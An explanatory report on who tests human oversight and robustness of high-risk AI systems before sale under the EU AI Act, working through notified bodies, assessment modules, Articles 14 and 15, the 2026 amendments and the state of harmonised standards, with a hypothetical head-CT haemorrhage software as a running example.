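# Certifying AI products before sale: who should test human oversight and robustness, and how

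## What is conformity assessment?

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a product meets the requirements that a law sets for it. Lifts, toys and pacemakers must all go through it before a company can sell them in the European Union. The maker does the assessment alone for many products, but for others it must bring in an outside organisation that a state has authorised. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organisations, counts the process as conformity assessment even when it finds that the product fails.

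The EU has had a law of this kind for artificial intelligence, the AI Act, since August 2024. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The Act requires conformity assessment for "high-risk" AI systems. The requirements for these systems include human oversight (people can monitor the system and intervene to prevent or reduce harm) and robustness (the system keeps performing under errors, faults, unusual inputs and changed conditions).

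A hypothetical company sells software that reads CT scans of the head (cross-sectional X-ray images) and reports whether there is a haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). A hospital buys the software. A radiologist there reviews each scan alongside the software's answer, which they can override. In the AI Act's terms, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The radiologist is the overseer.

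Each scan can end in one of four ways. The software may be right and the radiologist accepts its answer. It may be wrong and the radiologist overrides it, which is the purpose of having a radiologist there. If the software is wrong and the radiologist accepts its answer, a patient with a bleed goes untreated or a patient without one gets treatment for it. In a false override, the software is right but the radiologist overrides it, so the oversight itself causes the harm.

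### From the law to the CE mark

Most EU product laws follow a common template, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). Together with a regulation on accreditation and market surveillance from the same year, it forms the core of the EU's New Legislative Framework. Later lawmakers may depart from the template where a sector needs something different. The medical device rules, for example, have their own procedures, though these are similar to the common ones.

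Under the template, lawmakers write only "essential requirements" into the law, phrased as results to achieve rather than specifications such as a screw size or a voltage. The wording must still be precise enough to bind a manufacturer and to let someone assess a product without relying on a technical standard.

The technical detail comes from harmonised standards. A European standards organisation writes one at the Commission's request, and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. Makers can meet the requirements another way, but they then have to show that their solution works. Member states and the Commission can object to a standard that falls short of the law, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw its listing.

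The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, and to clarify the use of "common specifications" as a back-up when a standard is not ready. Until a standard or a common specification exists, the provider and assessor have only the legal text to work from. That is tolerable for requirements an engineer can measure, but much less so for effective oversight.

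The maker does the rest of the work because it knows the design and production process best. It compiles the technical documentation, carries out the assessment procedure or has it carried out, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the maker's own statement, for which it takes full responsibility, though shoppers often mistake it for an official seal of approval. Many products carry the mark without any outside examination before sale. Where an outside body takes part in checking production, its identification number follows the mark.

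The mark also does not prove that a product is safe. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that it does not protect the maker from product liability claims, and that in many cases a completed procedure does not show that the system meets every mandatory safety requirement.

The framework may change. The Commission's 2026 work programme included reviews of the framework, the standardisation rules and the market surveillance rules, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) groups under the name "European product act". Any new assessment procedures would take time to reach products because, as Jacobs and colleagues note, lawmakers would first have to write them into each product law.

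### Who checks whom

A conformity assessment body is an organisation that tests, inspects or certifies. A designated body is one that a state, in the EU or elsewhere, has authorised to assess other companies' products before sale. The EU calls these notified bodies because a member state notifies the Commission and the other member states that the organisation may assess a particular kind of product. Notified bodies are typically private firms. The provider chooses one, signs a contract with it, and must declare in writing that no other notified body has the same application.

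The European Parliament and Council set fairly strict conditions for these firms. A notified body may not design, make, sell, install, use or maintain the products it assesses, or act as a consultant on them. Its managers' and assessors' pay may not depend on the number of assessments they do or the results. It must have staff who know the technology, and liability insurance unless the state carries the liability. It may subcontract work only if the client agrees, and it remains fully responsible for that work. Critics of the whole system have long questioned whether firms that live on fees from the companies they assess can be independent.

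A national notifying authority decides whether a firm may become a notified body, monitors it afterwards, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its status. In Germany the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, does this for radio equipment, and its *Notification* describes how the agency takes on the corresponding tasks under the AI Act. Before a new body starts work, other member states and the Commission can object within two weeks if the firm holds an accreditation, or within two months if it does not.

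Accreditation certifies that a firm is competent to carry out one particular kind of assessment. Each member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, that issues it. Under EU law, accreditation is the preferred proof of competence, but a notifying authority may instead examine the firm directly and send its evidence to the Commission and the other member states. Accreditation bodies must themselves meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and they recognise one another's work under reciprocal agreements.

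These actors do most of their work before a product reaches a buyer, while market surveillance authorities deal with products already on sale. If such an authority has reason to think a product is dangerous, it evaluates the product against all the legal requirements and can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. It can do so even if the product is dangerous despite meeting every requirement, so the drafters clearly did not expect conformity assessment to catch everything.

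The 2008 template places legal duties on "economic operators", which are manufacturers, their authorised representatives, importers and distributors, but not on whoever uses the product. The AI Act adds duties for the deployer, including a share of human oversight, to a system designed to regulate makers and sellers.

### Four kinds of assessment

"Assessment" covers several different activities, and an organisation that is good at one may be bad at another. The ISO/IEC 17000 series of international standards therefore sets separate requirements for the organisations that carry out each activity.

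| Activity | What the assessor does | Standard for the assessor | With the head-CT software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measures a characteristic by a fixed procedure | ISO/IEC 17025 | Runs the software on a thousand scans with known diagnoses and counts the errors |
| Inspection | Examines an item and judges whether it meets the requirements, often with professional judgement | ISO/IEC 17020 | Looks at the screen and judges whether a radiologist could notice and reverse a wrong answer |
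| Management-system audit | Examines how an organisation runs its work | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Checks how the company handles complaints and approves new versions |
| Product certification | Reviews the evidence on a product and decides whether to issue a certificate | ISO/IEC 17065 | Weighs the test results and the documentation, then certifies the software or refuses |

Jacobs and colleagues, who all work at the German accreditation body, explain the limits of each accreditation. A firm with only the audit accreditation has not shown that it can assess a technical system, and an inspection body has not shown that it can assess a company's quality management. For outside assessment under the AI Act, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers the product certification standard. Its reasoning, which seems right, is that the assessor has to look at the technical documentation as well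 as the management system.

These standards require assessors to be competent and impartial and to follow consistent procedures. The criteria a product must meet have to come from the law or from a product standard. A laboratory could therefore hold a valid testing accreditation and still have no agreed measure of whether a radiologist oversees the software effectively.

### Modules A, B and H1

Lawmakers decide how much outside checking a product needs by choosing from eight procedures in the 2008 Decision, called modules and lettered A to H. Several modules have variants. Lawmakers are supposed to match the module to the risk and avoid needlessly burdensome ones.

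Module A is internal control, in which no notified body takes part. The maker writes the technical documentation, which must include a risk analysis, the design, a list of the standards applied and the test reports. The maker then declares on its sole responsibility that the product complies, and keeps the declaration and the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for them. Many high-risk AI systems follow this procedure under the AI Act. The head-CT software could not, because most medical software needs a notified body under the EU's medical device rules, as CEN-CENELEC explains.

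Under module B, type examination, a notified body examines the design of the product. It may study a complete specimen, the documentation plus specimens of the critical parts, or the documentation alone. If the design passes, the body issues a certificate for that type. Because module B covers only design, another module must follow to ensure that the manufactured products match the approved type. This second step is very important for motorcycle helmets but matters much less for software, since every copy of a given version is the same.

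Under Module H1, "full quality assurance plus design examination", the notified body examines the product's design and the maker's quality management system, meaning the documented procedures for design, production and testing. At least one member of the audit team must have experience assessing that kind of product, and the team must visit the maker's premises. After approval, the body carries out periodic audits and may also visit unannounced and test the product. The maker needs further approval for any later change to the approved design that may affect compliance.

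CEN-CENELEC reports that under the EU's earlier medical device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to use full quality assurance (module H or H1), even where the law let them choose type examination, because nobody can test software exhaustively. Even a large sample of inputs leaves out nearly all those the software will receive, so the assessor also wants to know how the company writes, checks and monitors its code. The current regulations do not require software makers to use full quality assurance, but CEN-CENELEC knows of none that chooses type examination instead.

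The AI Act's own procedure for outside assessment largely mirrors H1, and Jacobs and colleagues defend that design. They argue that a single examination of the product is inconclusive because some AI systems go on learning after sale and many are black boxes whose behaviour no one can adequately predict. The assessor therefore has to look at the organisation behind the product and keep looking over time. The first reason does not apply to a company that freezes its head-CT software between releases, but the second does, because good results on a thousand test scans are limited evidence of how the software will handle a scan from a machine that the test set did not include. Jacobs and colleagues also insist on examining the system itself, since an audit of procedures cannot replace that.

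### Why oversight is an odd thing to certify

Product law has long dealt with users through instructions and warnings. A ladder can pass its assessment even though some buyers will stand on the top rung. Human oversight is different because the user is one of the safeguards, and its effectiveness depends on how well a particular person does the job.

As an invented example, suppose the head-CT software misses ten of every hundred haemorrhages. In one hospital, a rested radiologist reads each scan before looking at the software's answer and catches eight of the ten. In another, a radiologist near the end of a night shift, with a long queue, sees the answer first and catches three. Two of every hundred haemorrhages go undiagnosed in the first hospital and seven in the second, even though the software, technical documentation and CE mark are identical.

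How well a radiologist oversees the software depends partly on the product. It matters whether the screen marks the region of the scan that led to the answer, whether an override takes one click or six, and whether the instructions describe the scans on which the software tends to fail. A notified body can examine all of these before sale.

The rest depends on the hospital, including who oversees the software, what training they have, how many scans they review an hour, and whether a junior doctor who overrides the software has to explain the decision to a superior. At the time of the assessment, the software may have no customers yet, in which case there is no such workplace to examine. Even later, module H1 gives a notified body the right to enter only the manufacturer's sites for design, manufacture, inspection, testing and storage, not hospitals.

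The company could run a trial of human oversight in a few hospitals and put the results in its documentation, which would be real evidence, but mainly about those hospitals. Robustness also depends on where people use the product, since scanners and patients vary between hospitals. However, a tester can collect scans from many hospitals and run the same software on them as often as necessary. Human oversight is harder to test repeatedly because radiologists get tired, learn from their mistakes and usually know when they are being tested.

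The legal definition of conformity assessment in the 2008 Decision covers services, persons and bodies as well as products, so in principle someone could assess the radiologist or the hospital. The modules, however, cover only the product and its maker. The notified body learns what happens in the hospital mainly through the provider, after the certificate has been issued and the radiologist has started using the product. The AI Act requires the provider to run a monitoring system that gathers information from the product's use, and Jacobs and colleagues explain that, in the procedure modelled on H1, the notified body's audits cover that system.

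## Which AI systems must an outside body assess before sale?

Many high-risk AI systems are never assessed by a notified body. Whether one is involved depends on why the system counts as high-risk and sometimes on whether the provider has followed harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which took effect in July 2026, changed several of these rules and postponed their start.

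### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes by which an AI system can count as high-risk. The first is for products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft. Annex I lists the relevant laws. The AI system must be a regulated product, like the head-CT software, or a safety component of one, like a camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone walks into its cell. The law on that product must also require a third party to assess the product before sale.

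The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and access to credit, where a system can damage people's rights without injuring anyone. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see that reasoning.

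The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products under the eleven laws in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Act does little more than define which AI systems are high-risk. Lawmakers are supposed to write corresponding requirements into each sector's own rules. Until they do, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, there is no procedure for checking a car's AI against the Act's requirements.

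### What counts as a safety component

The European Parliament and Council thought the original definition of "safety component" was too unclear for providers to apply and likely to make systems high-risk without good reason. Under the new text, a component has a safety function only if the provider means it to stop or reduce dangers to the health and safety of people or property. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

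The exclusion does not cover systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, because the Act's next paragraph brings them back in, whatever their purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two examples from household gas appliances. An AI system that tunes combustion for efficiency has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only learns when the household wants heating is not a safety component, because its failure would waste money and make the home less comfortable. The Commission published this draft in May 2026, under the old definition, but the new wording seems to lead to the same answers. The guidelines are not binding, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

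The paragraph that brings systems back mentions only "health and safety", whereas the definition adds "of persons or property". The court may therefore have to decide whether the paragraph covers a system that endangers only property, such as an optimiser that could burn down an empty warehouse.

Third-party assessment of a connected product also no longer counts toward the second condition of Article 6 if it is required on grounds such as radio interference. EU law requires a notified body to assess some radio equipment because it might interfere with other signals, and an appliance with an AI safety component could previously have met the condition for that reason alone.

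### Which assessment each route leads to

Article 43 requires internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit. Under this procedure, the provider checks its own quality management system as well as its technical documentation.

The exception is biometrics, which covers remote identification, categorising people by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. The provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, it must have a notified body assess the system.

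Providers currently have almost no harmonised standards to apply. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, with the rest still in development. The published standard covers quality management, which the Act treats separately from human oversight and robustness.

Products covered by the laws listed in Section A of Annex I follow the assessment procedure in those laws, with the AI Act's requirements added. The same applies to a system that also falls under Annex III. If the product law requires assessment by a notified body, that assessment must also cover human oversight and robustness.

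The 2026 regulation requires a notified body to examine both the AI system and the provider's quality management. Jacobs and colleagues had complained that the original text allowed a notified body, for some products, to examine the system without examining quality management. The Commission's proposal for the amendment added the quality management audit but dropped the compulsory examination of the system.

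Some product laws, including the one on toys, let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues argued that an AI safety component in such a toy is still high-risk, because Article 43 sets conditions for this situation that would otherwise be pointless. The European Commission took the same view in its draft guidelines, and the amended Article 43 is hard to read any other way.

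The amended article also clarifies that an AI safety component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the toy law offers internal control, the toymaker can still choose it, but only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight and robustness. If these are not ready by August 2028, the toymaker will need a notified body. Once they are ready, fewer toys and biometric systems will need one, so much will depend on how well the standards deal with oversight and robustness.

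### Four cases

| System | Why it is high-risk | Requirements start | Outside body before sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-CT software | It is a medical device that needs a notified body | 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| Hiring tool | Annex III lists employment | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Face recognition at a private site | Annex III lists remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 | Yes, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications |
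| Robot with an AI safety stop | It has a safety component, if machinery law requires a third party | 2 August 2028, through machinery law | Yes, if the safety stop counts as "self-evolving"; otherwise it depends on the machine |

The head-CT software is the simplest case. The medical device rules put software in their highest class, class III, if it informs diagnostic decisions that may cause death or irreversible harm. A missed haemorrhage can kill, so the software probably belongs in class III, but classes IIa and IIb also require assessment by a notified body. The company cannot avoid that assessment by applying standards. For now, a body that already assesses medical devices may also check the AI Act's requirements, if the authorities have examined it against some of the Act's conditions for notified bodies. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

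Suppose the hiring tool ranks applicants and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The recruiter's involvement does not take the tool out of the high-risk category. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final one. A tool that only converts CVs to a common layout could perhaps use the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but this one cannot, because ranking people by their likely performance is profiling. The provider must therefore meet all the requirements, including the one on human oversight, but it checks its own compliance before sale, without an outside body.

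Whether a face-recognition system needs outside assessment depends on how the site uses it. If cameras in a shopping centre compare every passing face with a list of banned customers, the system performs remote identification, and without standards a notified body must assess it. Employees who step up to a reader at the office door take part knowingly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, classifies a sensor at the door as not high-risk, though both products could use the same matching software. Separate rules determine who assesses systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

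The rules for machinery changed the most. Until July 2026 it was in Section A, so the robot's manufacturer would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council moved it to Section B to avoid this overlap. Article 6 still determines whether the safety stop is high-risk, but the AI Act's requirements will not apply to the robot directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation on oversight, robustness, quality management and incident reporting. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those for the AI Act.

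Some machinery still needs outside assessment after the move, because the Machinery Regulation has its own list of products that always need a notified body, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. Jacobs and colleagues point to an entry for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A camera system that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits this entry, but one that the manufacturer trained once and then froze may not, in which case the manufacturer might be able to use internal control. If machinery law then does not require a third party, the safety stop is not high-risk either, and the new requirements on human oversight and robustness will not apply to it.

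### Why the dates moved

Under the original Act, the rules would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The new dates give providers sixteen more months for Annex III systems and twelve more for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council say the delay is justified because standards, common specifications and guidance are lacking, and because member states have been slow to set up national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. In their view, the added costs of keeping to the original timetable would have outweighed the benefits.

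The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament reports that the standards organisations missed both that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, *AI Act* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Act as overregulation, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. This understates the importance of the transfer of machinery and the new audit of quality management, though it fairly describes the position on standards. The regulation urges the Commission to have the standards ready in time, but the dates are fixed and will apply even if the standards are late.

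A provider that sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company with head-CT software nearly ready in the summer of 2028 would therefore have a reason to rush the first sale and then avoid significant design changes, which is a poor way to develop medical software. The software would still have to comply with the medical device rules. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply with the new requirements by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

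### Products that slip through

The first route depends on earlier decisions by other lawmakers, usually made without AI in mind, about which toys, boats or boilers were dangerous enough to need third-party assessment. The AI Act adopts those decisions. Jacobs and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw, because adding AI to a product that never needed outside assessment may make it much more dangerous without changing its classification. The Act's recitals state that AI can bring risks that the product laws do not address. Machinery law has an entry on self-evolving systems and the medical device rules have a similar provision, but most of the other laws in Section A do not.

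The European Commission mentions smart door locks, for example, among the home devices that might contain a safety component, and a lock that fails to open in a fire could kill someone. Yet the law on radio equipment lets manufacturers assess safety themselves, through internal control, whether or not they apply harmonised standards. Any third-party assessment for radio interference no longer counts towards high-risk status. So unless another product law applies, the AI in the lock appears to escape the requirements.

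Jacobs and colleagues most want to close the gap for custom-made medical devices. The medical device rules exempt these devices from third-party assessment, except for class III implants, and rely on other safeguards. An AI system in an exempt device is therefore not classed as high-risk, even if it is custom-made software that informs life-and-death decisions. Its provider avoids both assessment by a notified body and all the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight and robustness. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that lawmakers did not intend this, and they call for an urgent correction, which the 2026 regulation did not make.

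It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A custom-made device is one that a manufacturer makes to a written prescription for a particular patient, so ordinary hospital software like the head-CT tool does not qualify, however much a hospital adjusts its settings. The gap would grow if software made for individual patients became common, which is what worries Jacobs and colleagues.

### The dispute over internal control

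Lawmakers deliberately chose not to require outside assessment of AI systems for hiring, education and credit, at least for an initial period. According to the Act's recitals, professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, while these systems pose a different kind of risk. An engineer who certifies pressure vessels may not be qualified to judge whether a CV-ranking tool discriminates. Assessors are also in short supply, so requiring a notified body to assess every hiring and credit tool could leave providers waiting for months.

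The fees and delay of an outside assessment are another reason to limit its use, and they are harder on a start-up than on a large company. The European Parliament and Council already considered the compliance burden heavier than expected, even with internal control for most of Annex III.

The lack of standards is a weaker argument against requiring outside assessment than it first appears. Without standards, two notified bodies could reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring tool, but a provider that assesses itself works from the same legal text and has an interest in reading it generously. Article 43 is also inconsistent. It requires a notified body for face recognition when standards are missing, but prescribes internal control for hiring tools whether or not standards exist. Lawmakers may have considered biometrics more dangerous, which is defensible, but requiring a notified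 body in that case still implies that outside assessment has some value without standards.

Critics of internal control (module A) can also point out that, under the European Commission's guide to EU product rules, it is meant for products of low complexity that pose a low risk to the public. A hiring tool built on machine learning is not simple, and the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control involves only a one-time check of the provider's quality management and of its plans for monitoring the product after sale. A notified body would return to check whether the provider was following them.

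Errors in these systems are also hard to notice from outside, unlike a lift failure. An applicant whom the software ranked 212th, and whom the recruiter never looked at, cannot tell whether the ranking was wrong or whether the recruiter could realistically have corrected it. Under internal control, the provider decides what human oversight its tool needs and whether the tool provides it. Nobody else has to read the part of the technical documentation that covers oversight unless an authority asks for it.

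The shortage of competent assessors seems to be the best reason for the present arrangement, and that reason should weaken with time. Article 43 of the Act allows for this by letting the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III uses, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether the bodies have enough capacity. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, but the Commission does not have to use it.

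## What would the body examine?

Under the AI Act's procedure for outside assessment, set out in the European Commission's online text of *Annex VII*, a notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation of each AI system. A face-recognition company with no harmonised standards to apply must go through both parts. The head-CT company follows the medical device procedure instead, but its notified body must add the AI Act's checks on both the software and the quality management, so Annex VII is also a fair guide to what that body could do.

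No step obliges the notified body to watch anyone use the system, though several steps would allow it to.

### Annex VII step by step

The provider first applies for the audit. It lists the AI systems that its quality management covers and hands over its written procedures and the technical documentation for each system.

The notified body then decides whether the procedures satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires them to cover design, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, and testing before, during and after development. At the head-CT company, an auditor might find a rule that every new screen layout must go through a trial with ten radiologists, or that every release must be tested on scans from each major brand of scanner. The auditor can check that staff follow these rules, but an audit of procedures need not establish whether the radiologists in the trial caught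 the software's mistakes.

A second application covers the technical documentation, and Annex IV of the Act lists what it must contain. For robustness, the provider must describe its test data, name its metrics and include dated and signed test reports. For oversight, however, it must include an assessment of the measures needed, which someone could write without consulting users such as radiologists. The entry on metrics also mentions the Act's other requirements, so an assessor could argue that the file should include test results on oversight too.

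While examining the file, the body can get full access to the provider's training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires. This helps mainly with robustness. An assessor can check whether scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, which would make the results look better than they should, or whether nearly all the test scans came from one hospital. The provider will have comparable data on oversight only if it has run a trial.

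The body's most important power is to demand further evidence or further tests. If the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". These tests can concern any of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The body could therefore ask the head-CT company to test its software with twenty radiologists, or recruit the radiologists and run the test itself. But nothing in the annex clearly forbids the body from accepting a description of the override button instead. Without an agreed measure of good oversight, it is hard for the body to judge whether the provider's tests are adequate, and therefore whether it must run its own.

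The body can access the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and made a reasoned request. The parameters help in testing robustness because a tester can use them to search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, but they provide almost no information about how well the radiologist oversees it.

If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, which can carry conditions on its validity. In principle, a body could certify the head-CT software only for hospitals where the radiologist records a reading before seeing the software's answer, but the annex gives it no way to check that hospitals comply. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

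After certification, the body audits the provider periodically and may run new tests on certified systems. The provider must let it into the premises where design, development and testing take place. Those premises could be read to include a partner hospital where the provider tests its software, but the provider cannot admit anyone to a reading room it does not control.

### Why one half is not enough

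As Jacobs and colleagues argue, neither half can replace the other. Examining the product alone does not show how the company will deal with problems that appear after sale.

An audit of the company alone, by contrast, can overlook defects in the product. A company may document every design decision, train its staff well and answer complaints within a week, and still sell software that misses bleeds.

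The original Act did not always require both checks for AI in regulated products, because its procedures came from the product laws. Jacobs and colleagues found module H1 in only two of the laws concerned, those on lifts and cableways. The amended Article 43(3) requires both checks, which resolves their objection.

That is a better answer for robustness than for human oversight, which also depends on the radiologist and the hospital. Neither half of the procedure examines them directly. The procedure comes closest when the body audits the provider's monitoring after sale, since that monitoring can draw on information from particular deployers. If the head-CT company collects override rates from its hospitals, the auditor can read them. But a rate of 2% could mean either that the software is seldom wrong or that the radiologists seldom check its output.

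### Five abilities of an overseer

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as amended to July 2026) lists five abilities, and the provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to exercise them, as appropriate and proportionate.

A notified body that takes the word "effectively" seriously should want at least some evidence from users, and Annex VII lets it demand that. The word would have little point if a company could satisfy it with a system that nobody manages to oversee in practice. A provider could argue for less evidence by stressing that the system must only enable a radiologist to notice an error, not ensure that they do. It could then treat the list as a set of design features, such as instructions, warnings and an override button.

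The overseer must first be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. For the head-CT software, this might mean instructions that warn of poor results on thin bleeds along the skull, and a visible alert when a scan is too blurred to analyse. An assessor can read the instructions and trigger the alert, but these checks don't show whether the radiologist has understood the warning.

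The next ability is to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A radiologist who can define automation bias may still accept nine out of ten wrong answers. But the text requires only awareness, and a company could argue that a sentence in the training material provides it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for mitigating the bias as asymmetrically divided. The provider must enable awareness, but the deployer sets the workload and the time allowed for each scan.

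Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "82", a radiologist needs to know whether this is the probability of a bleed, the model's confidence in its answer, or a measure of urgency. An assessor can spot an unlabelled number without recruiting any users, but users may still misread a clearly labelled one, and only a test with users would reveal that.

The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing an output is harder once other people have acted on it. In the hospital, it may mean removing a false alert from the patient's record and telling the surgeon who has seen it. In hiring, the rejection email may already have gone out. Even if the software includes an override button, the employer decides whether a junior doctor will get into trouble for pressing it.

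Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or to stop the system, through a stop button or similar procedure, and leave it in a safe state. This is the easiest ability to certify, because an engineer can press the button and check the result. A safe state for a factory robot may be a motionless arm. For the head-CT software, it presumably means that unread scans return to the ordinary queue, which helps only if the hospital still has enough staff to read them.

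For remote biometric identification, the deployer also may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. In a shopping centre that looks for banned customers, two guards would each have to compare the faces before anyone approached the customer. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A provider can program the system to withhold a match until two people have logged in and confirmed it. An assessor can test that lock, but the lock cannot prevent the second guard from simply agreeing with the first.

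### What the provider can leave to the hospital

Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. The choice affects how much a notified body can check. Suppose the head-CT company wants radiologists to form their own opinion before seeing the software's answer. It could hide the answer until the radiologist has entered a reading, and an assessor could confirm within minutes that this works. If the company instead writes in the instructions that radiologists should read the scan first, the assessor can confirm only that the instructions say so.

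A provider has some reason to prefer the second option, since it costs less to build and hospitals may not want software that slows their radiologists down. The law requires the measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, but this still leaves the provider considerable choice.

Under Article 26, the hospital, as deployer, must follow the system's instructions, monitor how it performs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital remains free to organise its own staff and resources. A notified body does not check whether the hospital fulfils these duties. A hospital that assigns oversight to an untrained junior doctor may break the law, but the software's certificate remains valid.

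### Accuracy, robustness and attack

Article 15 is much more about the product. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, including those caused by contact with people and other systems. Back-up systems are one permitted way to achieve this. Providers of systems that learn after sale must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning.

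The article separately requires resilience to people who try to manipulate the system. It mentions corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

An assessor can test most of this without a radiologist, but still has to decide what counts as a pass. Suppose the head-CT software misses 5% of haemorrhages on clean scans, 9% when the patient has moved, and 20% on scans from one old scanner. The company's instructions must state the expected performance, and might exclude the old scanner. Whether 9% is "appropriate" depends on how often patients move, how well radiologists do without the software, and how much harm a missed bleed causes. Article 15 sets no figure for any system, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that lawmakers knew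 these were missing.

Robustness also depends a little on the workplace. Article 26 requires a deployer that controls the input data to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that changes its scanning settings can end up using the software in conditions the company didn't test.

| Demand | What it describes | What a body could check before sale |
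|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and spot anomalies | Product and person | Instructions and alerts; users' understanding, in a trial |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Mainly the person | Warnings and training material; users' behaviour, in a trial |
| Interpret the output | Product and person | Labels and explanations; users' interpretations, in a trial |
| Override or reverse | Product and workplace | The override function, but not whether staff feel free to use it |
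| Stop safely | Mainly the product | The stop function, but not the hospital's fallback |
| Two-person biometric check | Product, person and workplace | The software lock, but not the independence of the two people on site |
| Assign competent, supported overseers (Article 26) | Person and workplace | Nothing beyond the provider's instructions |
| Accuracy, robustness and resistance to attack | Mainly the product | Performance on test data and under simulated attack |

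### Where the standards stand

Harmonised standards could turn these phrases into something an assessor can apply, but only one is ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the quality management standard in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which it applies as a harmonised standard, after the Commission published the decision on it in the Official Journal.

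CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard released for comment in October 2025, helps with the audit half of Annex VII. It defines quality as compliance with the law, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 includes what customers expect. For risks to fundamental rights, the draft mentions tests under real-world conditions as one way to find out whether a safeguard works. But a management standard can require a company to plan its tests without specifying how many errors a radiologist should catch.

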